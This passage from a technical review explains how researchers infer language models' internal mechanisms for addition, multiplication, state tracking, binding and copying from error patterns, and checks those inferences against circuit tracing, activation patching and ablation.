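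A network could use a short lookahead or a noisy estimate for carrying, whether it has a separate component for carries or handles carries and digits with the same parameters. Neither explanation therefore shows which design the network has, and finding out requires evidence from inside the model.

### Errors that build up with length

Even a network with a correct rule would make errors if it applied the rule slightly unreliably, and longer sums would give it more chances to fail. In the simplest account, each step fails independently with probability p, so the chance of a correct answer after n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ.

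Bie and colleagues found some support for independent failures in close carry errors. They chose sums in which exactly 15 columns added up to 9 or 10, and counted how many of these columns a model got right before its first mistake. If a model fails at each column independently with probability p, it gets exactly i columns right before the first mistake with probability p(1 − p)ⁱ. The observed pattern was often close to this, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last of the 15 columns.

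Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that their data on how accuracy changes with length didn't fit the assumption that errors are independent. They propose instead that small errors in attention accumulate until they cross a threshold. In their account, a real transformer's parameters differ slightly from those of an ideal one that always solves the task. As the context grows, the real model gives a little unwanted attention to more and more irrelevant tokens, which moves its final vector away from the ideal model's. If the vector moves far enough, the model outputs the wrong token.

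They assume that the largest error in an answer has q independent parts, each drawn from a bell curve whose width grows in proportion to the length c. The probability that the whole answer is right is then:

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version, which stops the integral early. The parameter r measures the noise, and q roughly measures how many plausible wrong tokens compete with the right one. When q = 2, the formula becomes much simpler:

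a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

With r = 0.0001, a length of 100 makes rc² equal to 1, so the accuracy is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. The last column of the table uses independent errors with p = 0.46% per digit, which gives the same accuracy at length 100:

| Length | Raju and Netrapalli's formula | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

Their formula keeps accuracy close to 100% for short problems and then makes it fall quickly. Independent errors cause a steadier decline.

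Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted most of the results well. In some tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the prompt contained the full procedure, and accuracy still collapsed on long problems. This is a reason not to conclude from such a collapse that a model has no general procedure. But the fit doesn't confirm every step of the derivation, because the formula has two adjustable parameters and a version in which the errors from different tokens are uncorrelated fitted about as well.

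The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bie and colleagues fixed the number of difficult columns and recorded where the first mistake occurred. Raju and Netrapalli varied the length and checked only whether the whole answer was right. Mistakes could be independent at any one length and still become more frequent as the numbers get longer. To match the formula in the table, p would have to rise from 0.04% per digit at length 50 to 0.75% at length 200. Repeating Bie and colleagues' test at several lengths would show whether p rises.

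### Does Gemini 2.5 Pro change its method?

The formula failed completely for one combination, Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where the errors were erratic. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that the model uses different algorithms for different lengths, so no single pair of values for q and r can describe its errors. If they are right, the model is selecting between routes.

In a test of the idea, all three models received a seven-step procedure that did not use the word "addition". They had to split each number into digits, reverse the lists, pair the digits, add each pair, handle the carries, reverse the result and join it into a number. With these instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy followed the curve.

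This is consistent with a change of algorithm, but the instructions that kept the method constant also made the model write out every pair of digits. Bie and colleagues found that most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors in addition were misalignments, and writing out the pairs should prevent many of those. So the erratic results might come from a single method that sometimes misaligns the digits. Another reason for caution is that the fitted value of q with the fixed procedure was 0.56 for this model, which is hard to interpret as a number of competing tokens.

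Another experiment suggests that models lose track of which digit belongs where. Raju and Netrapalli asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to label every digit with a power of x to show its place before multiplying. With this prompt, Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the ordinary one.

A better test for a change of algorithm would look for a length at which the kind of error changes suddenly, for example from misalignments to missed carries. If the change came at the same length for many different numbers, selection between methods would be a much more natural explanation than noise.

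### Wrong digits or wrong values?

Errors may also show how a model represents numbers. A model that estimates the size of the answer should make mistakes close to the right value, while one that works out each digit separately can be off by a little or a lot, depending on which digit is wrong. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva observe that errors are often spread across the digits of an answer rather than clustered around its value, and argue that models represent numbers digit by digit.

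Bolton and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. They gave small open models 16,991 multiplication problems and allowed no written working. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average.

A model's wrong answers can be close to the right ones on average even if it doesn't estimate the size of the answer. The right answer to 99 × 55 is 5445. Lowering the tens digit by 2 gives 5425, which is off by less than 0.4%, while changing the first digit by 1 gives an error of 18%. A model that works digit by digit will therefore also produce near misses if it usually gets the first digits right.

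Networks can learn the first digits of an answer first without representing how large the numbers are. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers. The networks learned the highest digit of the answer first, then the lower ones in turn, even when they had to write the answer backwards. Zhao and colleagues explain this by the statistics of the training examples. The first digit of one input helps predict the first digit of the answer. But when the inputs are random, a single input digit doesn't by itself help predict the lower digits of the answer, so the network can't easily learn those first.

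### Even and odd errors

Qwen3.5-2B's wrong tens digits are more informative than the size of its errors. In 92.7% of 3,542 cases, the wrong digit and the right one were both even or both odd. Random wrong digits would do this 44.4% of the time. An imprecise estimate of the answer's size should change the tens digit by 1 at least as often as by 2, so it can't easily explain this pattern.

| Model | Wrong tens digits that stay even or odd | Problems correct |
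|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Bolton and colleagues suggest that Qwen models track a digit's parity (whether it is even or odd) more reliably than the digit itself. Parity is the easier of the two, since anyone who knows the digit also knows its parity, so the result could be a resource artefact and may not require a separate mechanism for parity.

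A digit's parity and its remainder after division by 5 together determine the digit. If separate mechanisms handled the two, noise should sometimes spoil the parity and leave the remainder intact, making the digit wrong by exactly 5. Only 7.3% of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong tens digits had the wrong parity, so at most 7.3% were off by exactly 5, compared with about 11% if the wrong digits were random. The errors therefore show at most one half of a double dissociation, the half where the remainder is wrong and the parity is right.

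The error pattern also changed between columns of the answer. In the ten thousands column, 64% of the wrong digits were off by 1, and in the hundred thousands column 85% were, which looks more like a faulty carry. Llama and Gemma didn't show the parity effect, perhaps because they got too few problems right. The noisy carry model fitted multiplication worse than a flat line did, possibly because carries in multiplication can be much larger, such as the carry of 17 into the hundreds in 99 × 99.

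Small models make both digit-by-digit errors and errors that are close to the right value. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) lists categories drawn from their mistakes on four-digit multiplication, including wrong carries at column sums of 9 or 10, single wrong digits, and answers that are off by a small amount. Neither kind of error is enough to identify a mechanism.

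### Partly learned skills in small transformers

Zhao and colleagues also trained small transformers to sort four numbers and found errors that resemble "ated". Given 4661 and 4652, for example, a network might swap the last digits and write 4651 and 4662, which weren't in the list. They attribute such errors to competition between skills that the network learned at the same time. As with "ated", the errors may also come from how the network produces its output, because it writes one digit at a time and nothing forces it to copy a whole number.

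Another of their networks learned to classify one number as greater than, less than or equal to another. When two numbers differed only in the thousands digit, its accuracy rose, fell temporarily while it was learning to answer "=", and then recovered. The three matching digits had encouraged the "=" answer. This is a small version of the U-shaped curve seen when children learn verbs, and it shows that learning a new response can disrupt an old one even in a network without separate routes built in for them.

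### A network reported to be perfectly systematic

Looking for errors can also test a claim that a network has learned general rules. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni described a transformer that learned miniature languages from a few examples in its input. They presented it as an answer to a 1988 challenge by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. People who understand "John saw Mary" also understand "Mary saw John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property **systematicity** and argued that there is no reason to expect it of neural networks.

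Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, re-examined the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. In its languages, some invented words stand for coloured discs and others for operations. With English in place of the invented words, one of the test phrases might be:

red surround blue after blue thrice

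"Red surround blue" means red, blue, red, and "blue thrice" means blue, blue, blue. "After" swaps the two phrases around it, so the answer is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The examples show blue only by itself, so the network has to combine it with the operations for the first time.

Goodale and Mascarenhas tried 100 random phrases with every possible pairing of words and colours. The network got 51 phrases right under every pairing, 24 under some pairings, and 25 under none. It got the phrase above right 46% of the time. Some of its wrong answers would be correct if "surround" applied to everything after it, and counting those as correct raises the score to 70%. Yet the network could handle "blue surround blue after blue thrice", which Lake and Baroni had used in their test.

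The network's accuracy also depended on the colour. It got the phrase right 62% of the time when the new colour was green, but only 16% when it was yellow. A rule that applies to any colour should work equally well for both, so this difference counts against the idea that the network relies on such a rule alone. The network could still have a good rule but a poor representation of yellow.

The errors with repetition are harder to explain away. During training, every operation produced between 2 and 8 discs. The network couldn't learn to repeat a colour 9 times, or even once. It also failed to copy an answer from its own input when the rule was outside this range, so those failures might come from a general problem with unfamiliar lengths. But Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any operations of length 4, and it couldn't reliably repeat a colour 4 times, although its training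 had included lengths 3 and 5. They didn't test people on the new problems, but they expect people to handle the missing length easily.

This failure is strong evidence that the network has no general component for "repeat n times". It isn't evidence for a blend, because a network with a separate component for each number of repetitions would fail in the same way. Perfect answers wouldn't have shown a general rule either. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that a language with only four sentences could be stored as a list, and a system that used the list would never make a mistake.

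## Error-based diagnoses checked against the model's circuits

Outputs alone could not show which parts of a model handle carrying. When a model's parameters are public, researchers can trace its **circuit**, the set of components that together produce a given behaviour, and may find that a diagnosis based on errors was wrong. The published cases show what kinds of diagnosis hold up, but they don't give a fair success rate, because researchers tend to pick networks and tasks they expect to understand.

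### GPT-J's errors of exactly ten

When GPT-J, the model that Hofmann and colleagues tested on invented adjectives, gives a wrong number for a sum, it is usually off by exactly 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave it all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and it got 80.5% right. When it answered with a wrong number, that number was 10 too small in 45.7% of cases and 10 too large in 27.9%.

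Anyone who learned to add in columns will suspect a carrying mistake when an answer is off by 10. Forgetting the carry in 27 + 38 gives 55 instead of 65, and carrying when it isn't needed makes the answer 10 too large.

A carry occurs only when the units digits add up to 10 or more, so if the model were forgetting to carry, the answers that are 10 too small should come from such sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether these sums were more common among those errors than among the others and found no significant difference.

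Too little data is unlikely to explain the non-significant result. GPT-J got 1,950 sums wrong and gave a number for more than half of them, so at least about 445 of its answers were 10 too small. With that many errors, a difference of ten percentage points would very likely have been significant. If forgotten carries caused all these errors, the units digits would add up to 10 or more in every one, compared with 45% of random pairs of digits. Forgotten carries can therefore explain only a small share of the errors.

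### Numbers on a helix

GPT-J has no columns to carry between, because it takes in each of these numbers as a single token. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that its internal activity for a number is well described by a straight line and four circles. The position on the line depends on the number's size. On each circle, the position moves round at a steady rate as the number increases, returning to the start after 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. A line and a circle together trace a **helix**, the shape of a spring, so they call the whole arrangement a helix. Its coordinates for a number a are:

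B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with a cosine and a sine for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

That makes nine coordinates, which a fitted matrix C converts into the model's activity, C × B(a).

To check that GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers patched in the fitted helix for a different first number and measured how much the logit of the matching answer rose. At the best layer, the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activity for that number and 6.13 for a standard nine-dimensional summary of the activity. The helix therefore preserves most of what the model needs for addition.

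Addition on a circle only requires rotation. On the circle of 100, each step is 3.6 degrees, so 27 is at 97.2 degrees and 38 at 136.8. The two angles add up to 234 degrees, which is the position of 65, and nothing has been carried. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks. In GPT-J, they describe three stages:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices of the two numbers to the last position.
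2. The multilayer perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum.
3. The multilayer perceptrons in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits, with help from a few attention heads.

They could not isolate the calculation that performs the rotation, so the central step is still partly a guess.

They blame the errors on the last stage. Numbers that differ by 10 have the same position on the circles of 2, 5 and 10, and only the circle of 100 and the line distinguish them. To illustrate, suppose each circle gives a candidate answer a score equal to the cosine of the angle between it and the right answer, and the model adds the four scores:

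| Candidate is off by | Circle of 2 | Circle of 5 | Circle of 10 | Circle of 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 5 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

A little noise could easily replace the right answer with one that is off by 10, but hardly ever with one that is off by 1. The equal weights are invented, but GPT-J's real logits also rise and fall with a period of 10. They slope downwards as the candidate answers get larger, which would explain why the model's answers are more often 10 too small than 10 too large.

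This explanation fits the errors well, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence against forgotten carries. Kantamneni and Tegmark considered a faulty carry and a faulty read-out, but GPT-J might instead put the sum slightly in the wrong place on the circle of 100 and then read that position correctly. A researcher could test this by decoding the helix of the sum on the problems that GPT-J gets wrong. If the helix holds the right answer, the fault is in the read-out.

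### Heuristics, and separate paths for size and last digit

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) give a different account of arithmetic in four models, mainly Llama3-8B but also GPT-J. They argue that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, rather than on a single algorithm. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. These small contributions add up, and the right answer usually gets the highest total.

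About 200 neurons in each of Llama3-8B's last 16 layers were enough to reproduce most of its performance on a given operation. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to a recognisable type of heuristic. Switching off all the neurons of a single type lowered accuracy on prompts that fitted the heuristic by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy usually fell less on other prompts.

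Nikankin and colleagues also asked why the method fails on some prompts. A shortage of heuristics does not seem to be the reason, because the prompts the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right. On the prompts it got wrong, though, the matching neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. This is weak evidence for their account, because almost any mechanism gives the right answer less support when it fails, and the researchers compared only 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones.

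The helix and the heuristics may partly be two descriptions of the same neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the important neurons in GPT-J respond with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron that responds to even numbers has a period of 2, and one that responds to sums ending in 5 has a period of 10. The two papers disagree about whether such neurons add up to one algorithm. The helix of the sum explained less of what Llama3.1-8B does than of what GPT-J does, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses modified or additional algorithms.

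*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, traces circuits in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and describes parallel paths for addition. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the answer is about 92. Another uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

This account can also produce errors of exactly ten without a carry. Suppose the model outputs the number closest to its estimate that has the right last digit. If the estimate slips from 92 to 89, the closest number ending in 5 changes from 95 to 85. If the estimate is good but the path for the last digit fails, the answer might be 94, which is close to 95 but ends in the wrong digit.

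| Account | Errors it predicts | Are the parts separate? |
|---|---|---|
| Helix | Mostly off by 10 | Unknown for individual circles |
| Many heuristics | Answers that fit most of the same patterns as the right one | Partly |
| Size and last digit | Off by 10 if the size is wrong, and a near miss if the last digit is wrong | Yes, if each path works without the other |

GPT-J's errors count heavily against forgotten carries, but they don't help much in choosing between the three alternative accounts, which all allow for them. The heuristics account gains the least support because it allows so many outcomes. In the example where the correct answer is 158, the wrong answer 168 is also even, ends in 8 and lies between 150 and 180. But 157 would be just as natural a mistake if the neurons for ranges were stronger than the ones for last digits.

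None of the three is a clear example of a modular mechanism. The heuristics resemble many overlapping routes whose outputs are summed. Removing one type of heuristic leaves most answers intact, but a neuron can belong to several types, and the removal can also worsen performance on prompts that don't fit the heuristic.

Removing all nine of the helix's dimensions from GPT-J's activity did about as much harm as removing that activity entirely. This shows that the helix matters, but not whether one circle can fail while the others keep working. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes an "addition module" that calculates a separate remainder for each circle. For 6 + 8, it separately finds that the sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, and of 4 when divided by 5 or by 10. An error pattern might not reveal these separate calculations, because the circle of 10 contains all the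 information in the circles of 2 and 5. A model could therefore lose either of the smaller circles and still get the same answers.

The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku are the best candidates for modules. If they are separate, removing the path for size should leave answers that end in the right digit but are off by multiples of 10, and removing the path for the last digit should leave answers of about the right size. Together, these results would be a double dissociation in the form of the errors.

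### From a circuit to a predicted error

Some networks do carry when they add. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found that small two-layer transformers use the first layer mostly to add the digits in each column. The second layer works out which columns need a carried 1 and adds it. Kruthoff calls this implementation modular and reports suggestive evidence of it in three language models with 7 billion parameters.

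A circuit like this can predict errors that nobody has noticed yet. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads to add five-digit numbers, with one token per digit. Like larger models, it writes from left to right and so has to predict carries in advance. To find the thousands digit, the heads supply the following information:

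| Head | Column | Information it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Third | Thousands | The last digit of the column's sum |
| Second | Hundreds | Whether the digits add up to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less |
| First | Tens | Whether the digits add up to 10 or more |

There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and Quirke and Barez suggest that the multilayer perceptron has memorized the right digit for each, though they haven't tested this part directly.

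With this method, the model can handle a carry that passes through one column. In 45 + 55, the tens add up to 9 and the units to 10, so the hundreds digit is correctly 1. But in 445 + 555, the tens and the hundreds both add up to 9, and the carry starts in the units. The heads that supply the thousands digit don't use the units, so they detect no carry from the tens, and the model should write 0 in the thousands place. Applying the method to every digit gives 0 instead of 1,000.

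Quirke and Barez then looked for this failure. The model's loss, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability, was low on simple cases like 45 + 55 and high on longer chains like 445 + 555. The failure persisted even though they had added examples of such chains to the training data. A second model, with different random starting weights and a different answer format, had the same weakness.

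Another of their results seems to conflict with this. For the whole category of sums that need a carry to pass through a 9, they report a final loss below 0.001, compared with 0.021 for sums that need no carrying. They warn that these averages aren't very informative, because the types of question differ so much in frequency. The category also includes simple cases as well as long chains, so accuracy on the long chains alone would be a much better check.

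Someone who saw only the model's answers would probably miss this failure. With random numbers, the thousands digit goes wrong this way in only 0.45% of sums (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.45), so most random sets of 100 sums wouldn't contain a case. A researcher who knows the circuit can work out which sums to try, which place will be wrong, and which digit will appear there.

The heads also provide some evidence of separate parts. On sums without carries, replacing the third head's output with its average raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing the same to either of the other two raised it only to 0.08. This is half of a double dissociation. The other half would be that removing the second head spoils only the carries, so that the model writes a digit exactly 1 too small wherever a carry is due.

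A follow-up, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), describes a method that fixes the weakness. It classifies each column as definitely causing a carry, definitely not causing one, or possibly causing one because its digits add up to 9. It then uses the columns to the right to settle the uncertain ones. In 555 + 448, the units cause a carry, which settles the tens and then the hundreds, so the answer correctly starts with a 1. A few sums like this can distinguish the two methods, even though both get nearly all random sums right. The test of the lookahead heuristic in larger models used the same idea, with the difficulty starting one column earlier.

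### Two ways to keep track of a shuffle

Errors gave a more reliable diagnosis in a task without numbers. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to give the order of three or five objects after each of up to 100 rearrangements in a row. Each model learned one of two methods. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model used the obvious method of applying the rearrangements one at a time.

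In the **associative algorithm**, the model combines neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, layer by layer. Applying four rearrangements a, b, c and d in order has the same effect as (ab)(cd), so one layer can work out ab and cd, and the next can combine the results. Each layer doubles the number of rearrangements covered, so seven layers are enough for 128.

The **parity-associative algorithm** first finds the parity of the whole sequence. Any rearrangement can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd, which is the same whichever swaps are used. To find the parity of the sequence, the model only has to count the odd rearrangements in it, which it can do in a few early layers. With three objects there are six possible orders, and parity rules out three of them. The model then finds the right one among the remaining three by combining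 neighbours, much as in the associative algorithm.

Li and colleagues used activation patching to tell the algorithms apart. They ran the model on one sequence and then on a copy with a different first rearrangement. During the second run, they restored the original activity at one layer, from the first position up to some later position, and checked whether the model gave its original answer again.

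- **Associative algorithm:** The effect of the first rearrangement moves further along the sequence with each layer, so the stretch of activity they had to restore grew exponentially with depth.
- **Parity-associative algorithm:** The result was the same if the two sequences led to orders with the same parity. If the parities differed, restoring part of the sequence after the early layers was not enough, because the wrong parity had already reached the last position. The model then tended to give an answer with the wrong parity, even when other information about the order was right.

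Linear probes agreed with the patching in every model. In models of the second type, a probe could read the parity from early layers, long before it could read the full order. In models of the first type, parity became readable only at the last layer or not at all.

The errors differed in the expected way. Both types of model were almost perfect up to about their training length, and then their accuracy dropped steeply. In models that used the parity shortcut, parity accuracy stayed above 98% for longer sequences than full-order accuracy did. In the others, both fell below 98% at the same length.

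Wrong answers can have the right parity by chance, so a small gap between the two scores isn't enough for a diagnosis. Of the five wrong orders of three objects, two have the right parity. A model that gets the order right half the time and otherwise picks a wrong order at random will get the parity right 70% of the time without any parity mechanism. This matters less at the 98% mark, where the same guessing would raise the parity score only to 98.8%.

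In later experiments, Li and colleagues classified models by their errors after 10,000 training steps, without waiting for the full patching and probing results to emerge. They found that GPT-2 models were split roughly evenly between the two algorithms, and that pretrained Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm but switched to the parity shortcut if they were first trained to predict parity. These results are only as reliable as the error-based classification, so they can't independently confirm it.

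This diagnosis worked better than the one for GPT-J because Li and colleagues had determined what each algorithm should look like inside the model and then found errors that matched. Blaming GPT-J's errors on the carry assumes that it adds column by column. Li and colleagues caution that a model using the algorithm must show these signatures, but that the signatures don't prove it uses the algorithm.

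The parity shortcut is also nearly modular. Patching can give the model the wrong parity while preserving some of the remaining information, and on long sequences the model loses the remaining information first while keeping parity. The two lie in separate directions of the model's activity when there are three objects, but they are less cleanly separated with five, and the part that identifies the remaining order seems fragile.

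### Remembering which things go together

Language models also have to remember which items in a text belong together. Consider this prompt:

"Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that models combine three mechanisms to answer such questions. The **positional mechanism** finds, for instance, that Tim is in the fourth pair and retrieves the drink in that pair. Researchers had mostly thought that models answer this way. The **lexical mechanism** finds the pair that contains the name Tim. The **reflexive mechanism** uses a pointer that leads directly to the word "tea". The model needs this pointer for questions like "Who loves tea?", where the answer, "Tim", comes before "tea" in the text. Attention only works backwards, so the model can't store "tea" at the word "Tim".

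In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to "tea", so correct answers can't separate them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore patched in activity from a second prompt:

"Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

They copied the activity at the last position, just before the model retrieves the answer, into the run on the first prompt. The possible answers then have different causes:

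| Answer | Mechanism | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| jam | Positional | The second question is about the second pair |
| ale | Lexical | Ann loves ale in the first prompt |
| pie | Reflexive | The pointer leads to "pie" |
| tea | None | The patch had no effect |

With 20 groups of items in the prompt, position controlled the answer almost completely when it pointed to the first or last group, but accounted for only about 20% of answers when it pointed to the middle. Many of the other answers there came from groups close to the one that position indicated. The pattern was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

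The researchers then wrote a formula for the score of group i, where P, L and R are the groups indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms:

score(i) = w₁ × N(i; P, σ) + w₂ × [i = L] + w₃ × [i = R]

Each w is a weight, and the weights of the lexical and reflexive terms depend on which group they point to. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it isn't, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each support a single group. N is a bell curve centred on P, so position also supports the neighbours of P. The width of the curve, σ, is larger in the middle of the list. If σ were 2, the next group would get 88% as much positional support as P, but if σ were 0.5, it would get only 14%.

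To test the formula, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared its predicted probabilities with those of a patched model, Gemma-2-2b. They used a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. The full formula scored 0.95 on average. A version in which position picks out a single group and nothing else matters scored 0.44, which is worse than treating all 20 groups as equally likely (0.50). The table shows what happened when they left out one term and fitted the rest:

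| Formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The lexical and reflexive terms show a clear double dissociation, but the researchers removed these terms from their formula, not from the model. They got more direct evidence by blocking attention inside the model. When the answer came first in its group, blocking attention from the word in the question to the matching word earlier in the text reduced accuracy to 6%. When the answer came last, the model still scored 90% with attention blocked from the word in the question to all the items in the list. So the reflexive mechanism needs a connection that the lexical one mostly does not need.

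The formula adds the three contributions, so this is a good example of summation. In the real model, however, the lexical and positional mechanisms aren't completely independent. When they point to nearby groups, the lexical contribution gets stronger and the positional one weaker.

The 0.95 measures how closely two probability distributions match after averaging over 150 patched runs for each combination of P, L and R. It doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of a model's mistakes. Most of the "wrong" choices in these runs come from the patch, and predicting a model's errors on ordinary prompts is a separate test.

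In the formula, P, L and R are all the same group when the model is unpatched, and the only wrong groups with support are the neighbours favoured by the bell curve. Ordinary errors should therefore cluster near the right group, especially in the middle of a long list. Someone who saw only these errors would reasonably conclude that the model retrieves items using an imprecise representation of position. They would have no reason to suspect the other two mechanisms, because those support only the right answer.

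## Removing parts of large language models

Ablation can reveal mechanisms that can't be detected from a model's ordinary errors. The ablated model answers using only its remaining parts, so its new errors may show what those parts do.

### Two ways to copy a text

A person can copy a line of print letter by letter or by taking in whole words. A random string of letters has to be copied letter by letter, but only taking in whole words helps if the copy has to be in another language.

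In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for two similar methods in four open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had found **induction heads**, attention heads that copy one token at a time. When a token appears a second time, the head raises the logit of the token that followed it the first time. This works for any pair of tokens, so the head behaves much like a rule. Feucht and colleagues call these token induction heads, and they suspected that models also have **concept induction heads**, which copy whole words.

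To find concept heads, they used words and names that take several tokens. For example, a model might split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". The test has four steps:

1. The first prompt contains some random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again followed by "w".
2. In the second prompt, other random tokens replace everything before the repetition, so there is nothing to copy.
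3. The experimenters take one head's output from the first run, at the last random token before the final "w", and patch it into the same place in the second run.
4. They measure how much the patch raises the probability of "ax".

A head's concept score is the average rise over 1,024 such items:

concept score = average of [P(second token, with patch) − P(second token, without patch)]

At the patched position the next token is "w", so a head that copies single tokens need not carry information about "ax". To find token heads, the experimenters replaced the word with random tokens and measured how much more likely the next token became. They also checked whether concept heads might copy several arbitrary tokens at once. The largest effect on the second of several random tokens was at most a third of the largest effect for names.

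In every model, the two scores were uncorrelated or negatively correlated across heads. The two types of head also attended to different tokens. Before copying "windowpane", which Llama-2-7b splits into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attended to "window" and concept heads to "ane", since models tend to store the meaning of a whole word at its last token. A few heads acted partly as both types.

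### What fails without each kind of head

The researchers then ablated the highest-scoring heads of each kind, replacing their activity with its average over unrelated text. Each test prompt had a list of ten words and a second list that matched it in some way, for example by translating it from French into English. The model had to supply the last word of the second list. Llama-2-7b gave these results:

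| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Changing to capital letters | Little change | Little change |

This double dissociation passes Shallice's stricter test, because each damaged copy of the model does better than the other on one of the tasks. It also resembles the dual-route theory of reading. Random tokens are like "wint", which only one route can handle, and English words are like "mint", which either can.

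Feucht and colleagues chose the token heads for their ability to copy random tokens, so it isn't surprising that the model can't copy random tokens without them. But the model can still translate without the token heads, and it needs heads chosen for copying names to translate French words. These results are more informative because the way the heads were selected didn't guarantee them.

In another experiment, the researchers recorded the activity of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7b translated a word from Spanish into Italian, then patched it into a run in which the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model tended to give the meaning of the Spanish word, but in Chinese. Patching the activity of a different group, the function vector heads, from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one kept the German word's meaning but changed the output language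 to English.

Ablating the function vector heads also damaged translation, so a model that can't translate may have lost either the meaning of the word or the instruction about which language to use. Its accuracy alone doesn't show which it lost, but its errors might, because a model that has lost only the instruction could still give the right meaning in the wrong language.

### Why a damaged model paraphrases

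With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7b stopped copying sentences exactly but kept much of their meaning. The original sentence began "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", and the model wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines". When Llama-3-8b had to copy a short Python loop, it wrote a one-line version instead.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that after "my comments", the concept heads and the rest of the model give "on" a logit of 3 and "to" a logit of 2, since both fit the meaning and "on" is more common. The token heads add 5 to the logit of "to" because it is the word in the original. "To" then has a logit of 7, which makes it about 55 times as probable as "on". Without the token heads, "on" is about 2.7 times as probable as "to".

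The paraphrases are better evidence for a second route than the accuracy scores are. If the model had only one way to copy and the ablation had weakened it, we might expect missing or garbled words, or a fluent sentence about something else. To paraphrase, the model must still be getting the meaning from the earlier text.

The example assumes that the model sums the two routes, but it would also paraphrase if it selected between them, using its token heads whenever they worked and its concept heads otherwise. Gradually weakening each set of heads, separately and together, would help to distinguish summation from selection, because under summation the effects on the odds should multiply.

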